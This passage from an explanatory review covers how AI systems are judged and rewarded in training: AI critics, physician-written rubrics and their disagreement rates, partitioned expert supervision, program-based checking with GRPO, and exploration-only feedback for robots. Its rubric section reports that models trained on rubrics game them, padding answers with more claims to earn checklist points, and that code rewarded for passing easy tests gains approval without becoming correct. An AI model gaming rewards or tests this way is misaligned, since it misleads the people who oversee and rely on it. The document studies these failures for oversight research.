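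In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also did less checking of their own when they had a critic. Among the gpt-oss judge's correct verdicts, the share that involved checking the solution fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't separate the effect of a weak critic from that of a passive judge.

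The critic's first message provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a developer could save money by asking for only one critique of each answer.

It is less clear that a critic would help a person judge specialist work. The judges here were all models, and nobody trained a policy on their verdicts. A judge of a programming task can also check an objection by working through the input said to break the program, but a lay rater who reads that a drug is unsafe for a particular patient may have no similar check and would have to trust the critic.

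### Criteria written by experts

Experts can also write rubrics, which a model can then apply to thousands of answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a common formula for turning a rubric into a reward:

reward = total weight of the criteria that the answer meets / total weight of all the criteria

For the calf question, a doctor might give 8 points for advising the patient to see a doctor today, 5 for mentioning a clot, 4 for asking about breathlessness and 3 for plain language. The answer that mentions a clot and advises seeing a doctor today earns everything except the 4 points for asking about breathlessness, so its reward is 16/20, or 0.8. The answer that diagnoses a strain earns only the 3 points for plain language, so its reward is 3/20, or 0.15.

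This gap reflects how much the doctor thinks each criterion matters, whereas a gap learned from comparisons reflects only how consistently raters choose.

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is the best-known medical example. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), HealthBench's developers worked with 262 physicians in 60 countries and produced 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics.

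Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 34 of HealthBench's criteria. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time. This gives an alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of a little under 0.4, which is low for yes-or-no questions about a specific answer. Disagreement rose to 25.8% on emergency referrals.

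Choosing physicians more carefully would probably not have helped much. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their marks, and removing the votes of seven unusual markers lowered disagreement by 0.06 points. The three psychiatrists, by contrast, varied widely in strictness.

Missing information had a clearer effect. When a conversation left out relevant context or had ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high as in conversations with no uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. A developer could therefore reduce disagreement by writing fuller cases, although Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that this kind of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation.

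Other medical rubrics have had similar results. Two physicians marking a Japanese version of HealthBench, *JHealthBench-L* (2026), agreed on 75.6% of the items that were worded identically for both (kappa = 0.51). Their total scores for the same case differed by 0.235 on average, so an answer's reward can depend heavily on who marks it. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared marks by 90 physicians, mostly residents, with marks by 45 more senior ones on 82,500 decisions about Chinese medical answers. It reported substantial but uneven agreement.

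Training on rubrics can raise scores on medical prompts. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. Every method that used a separate rubric for each prompt did better than the methods without rubrics. Model-written rubrics worked better when the model writing them had an expert reference answer, so some expert knowledge evidently reached the trained model.

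But HealthBench also marks answers with rubrics, so the training may partly have taught models to satisfy checklists. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) investigated this by comparing a model before and after rubric training. According to the summary in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), an AI judge using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts, while AI judges without rubrics preferred the original model's on 78.4%.

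The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that require something to be present, such as a particular fact. The model met 27.6% of these before training and 42.5% afterwards, but it did worse on criteria that require something to be absent. Its answers became longer and included more claims. On the calf question, a model could earn the points for mentioning a clot by listing every possible cause of leg pain, without making the danger clear to the patient.

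The judges without rubrics may have been wrong too, if they marked down long answers whose extra claims were true. Answers that met more of the factual criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.41) and slightly more incorrect claims (0.19), but the proportion of incorrect claims was no higher. A patient reading a longer answer could still come across more mistakes.

HealthBench is less exposed to this problem because it puts 22.5% of its weight on things that should be absent, compared with 8.6% for the main set of rubrics in the study. It also subtracts points for some faults.

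A good rubric still needs a judge that applies it correctly. *MetaRubric* (2026) found that AI judges sometimes give high marks for information or advice that the answer doesn't contain. Adding explicit checks for the required content and adapting the rubrics during training improved results on medical tasks. Developers can also watch for this problem during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, a stronger judge from a different model family re-marked the answers every 20 training steps, and the researchers counted the criteria that only the training judge had marked as met. Stronger judges make reward hacking less common but don't eliminate it, because a model can still exploit gaps in the rubric.

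### Experts who can only rule things out

Some questions cross so many specialties that no single expert can answer them. But a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out a heart problem. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such judgments alone.

Suppose a question has K possible answers, each belonging to a different specialty. The developer picks one specialist at random and asks whether the answer is the one in their field. If the specialist says no, the developer checks whether the model avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. Let q be the share of these questions on which it did. Then

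accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

The formula works because a model never picks the ruled-out option when it is right, and picks it one time in K − 1 when it is wrong. With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time is right 70% of the time.

Each of these answers carries less information than a full diagnosis, so the developer would need about 3.9 times as many to get an equally precise estimate for this model. With 16 options and a model that is right only 20% of the time, the developer would need 71 times as many.

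Yin and colleagues tested the method on several benchmarks, including one for sorting medical abstracts by type of disease. Combining a limited number of full answers with a larger number of ruled-out options gave more stable estimates than the full answers alone. They also used the estimates to choose how to organise several AI models into a team, and these teams did better than standard designs on three benchmarks.

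The researchers used simulated specialists rather than real ones. They generated the ruled-out options from the known answers, so the simulated specialists never made mistakes. If 5% of the "no" answers wrongly ruled out the correct option, the estimate would fall from 70% to 61% in the four-option example and from 20% to 9% in the 16-option example.

The method also requires a question with a fixed set of answers that match the experts' fields. A cardiologist and a lung specialist could each rule out causes of a patient's breathlessness, but they couldn't use this method to decide whether surgery is worth the risk. The experiments didn't use the labels to train a model's parameters, so they don't show how well the labels would work as a reward.

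### Letting a program check

A program can produce the verifiable rewards described earlier by comparing a final number with the known solution or running code against a set of tests. A proof checker goes further and verifies that every step of a formal proof follows from the ones before. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that such checks let developers evaluate many attempts without a person reading each one.

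They also describe a widely used training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another:

advantage = (attempt's reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight fail, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the problem.

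Automated checking is only as reliable as the standard it applies. When Wen and colleagues rewarded code for passing two easy tests, approval rose but correctness barely changed. Elasky and colleagues read debates about programming problems from an established benchmark and found cases where the tests didn't match the instructions. A proof checker can reliably verify a proof, but someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

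People also have to decide which problems are worth solving. A proof checker accepts valid proofs of trivial and important theorems alike, and code that passes every test may still be useless. Programs also can't replace human judgement on questions such as whether a proof shows insight, and the graders of research-level mathematics often disagreed on such questions.

Yang and colleagues note that exact checks are unavailable for much creative writing, open-ended question answering and complex work by AI agents, where several outcomes may be acceptable. They expect people to keep supplying objectives, safety constraints and independent audits even where models produce most of their own training tasks and rewards.

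### Feedback that only guides exploration

Rater errors do less damage when feedback affects what a model tries next but not what counts as success. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) describes such a method for robots. A person picks which of two situations the robot has reached is closer to the goal. A model learns from these choices to estimate the distance to the goal, and the robot usually returns to a promising situation and explores from there.

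The robot learns how to act from its own experience. If it tries to reach the microwave but ends up at the cupboard, training treats the attempt as a correct example of how to reach the cupboard. A rater who wrongly thinks the cupboard is closer to the goal can send the robot there too often, but the robot still learns accurately how to get to each place.

The researchers tested how much error the method tolerates by adding random noise to a simulated rater's estimates of distance. The robot had to cross four connected rooms to reach a goal about 1.6 units from its start, and the centres of neighbouring rooms were about 0.5 units apart. It still reached the goal when the noise was set to 1, but it learned more slowly as the noise increased. If 1 is the standard deviation of the error in each distance estimate, the rater would have chosen wrongly about 36% of the time between two positions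 a room apart, and about 13% of the time between the start and the goal.

The error was large but random. If the raters had all sent the robot towards the wrong room instead, it might still have reached the right one eventually, because it sometimes explores less promising places, but it could have taken much longer.

The same researchers found that, on most of their six simulated tasks, using feedback as a reward worked much worse than using it only for exploration. A reward model learned from noisy choices can give high scores to several wrong places, and a robot that maximises its score may get stuck in one of them. The real difference is probably smaller than these results suggest, because the two approaches also used different learning algorithms, and the one that maximised the reward generally needs more experience.

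People without special training can provide this kind of feedback. In one experiment, 109 volunteers in 13 countries made 2,678 comparisons for a simulated robot in a kitchen. Most volunteers spent only a couple of minutes on the task. The robot learned faster from their choices than from the simulated rater's.

*Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version of the method that lets robots practise without people repeatedly returning them to the start. In a simulated navigation task, it worked about as well with comparisons from 66 online workers as with those from 29 people, mostly experts in computer science and robotics. The researchers had already excluded 12 workers, mainly using questions with known answers. On real robots, 40 workers made 453 comparisons to help one cross a living room, and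 22 workers made 200 to help another push a bowl. Both robots also started with about ten demonstrations.

These results don't show that non-experts can replace experts in a narrow domain, since almost anyone can see whether a robot is getting closer to a microwave. The method also needs a goal that the system can tell it has reached, which the calf question lacks. Mathematics might suit the method better. Students could pick the more promising of two unfinished proofs, while a proof checker decided which finished proofs to accept. Poor choices by the students would waste time, but they couldn't make the checker accept a false proof.
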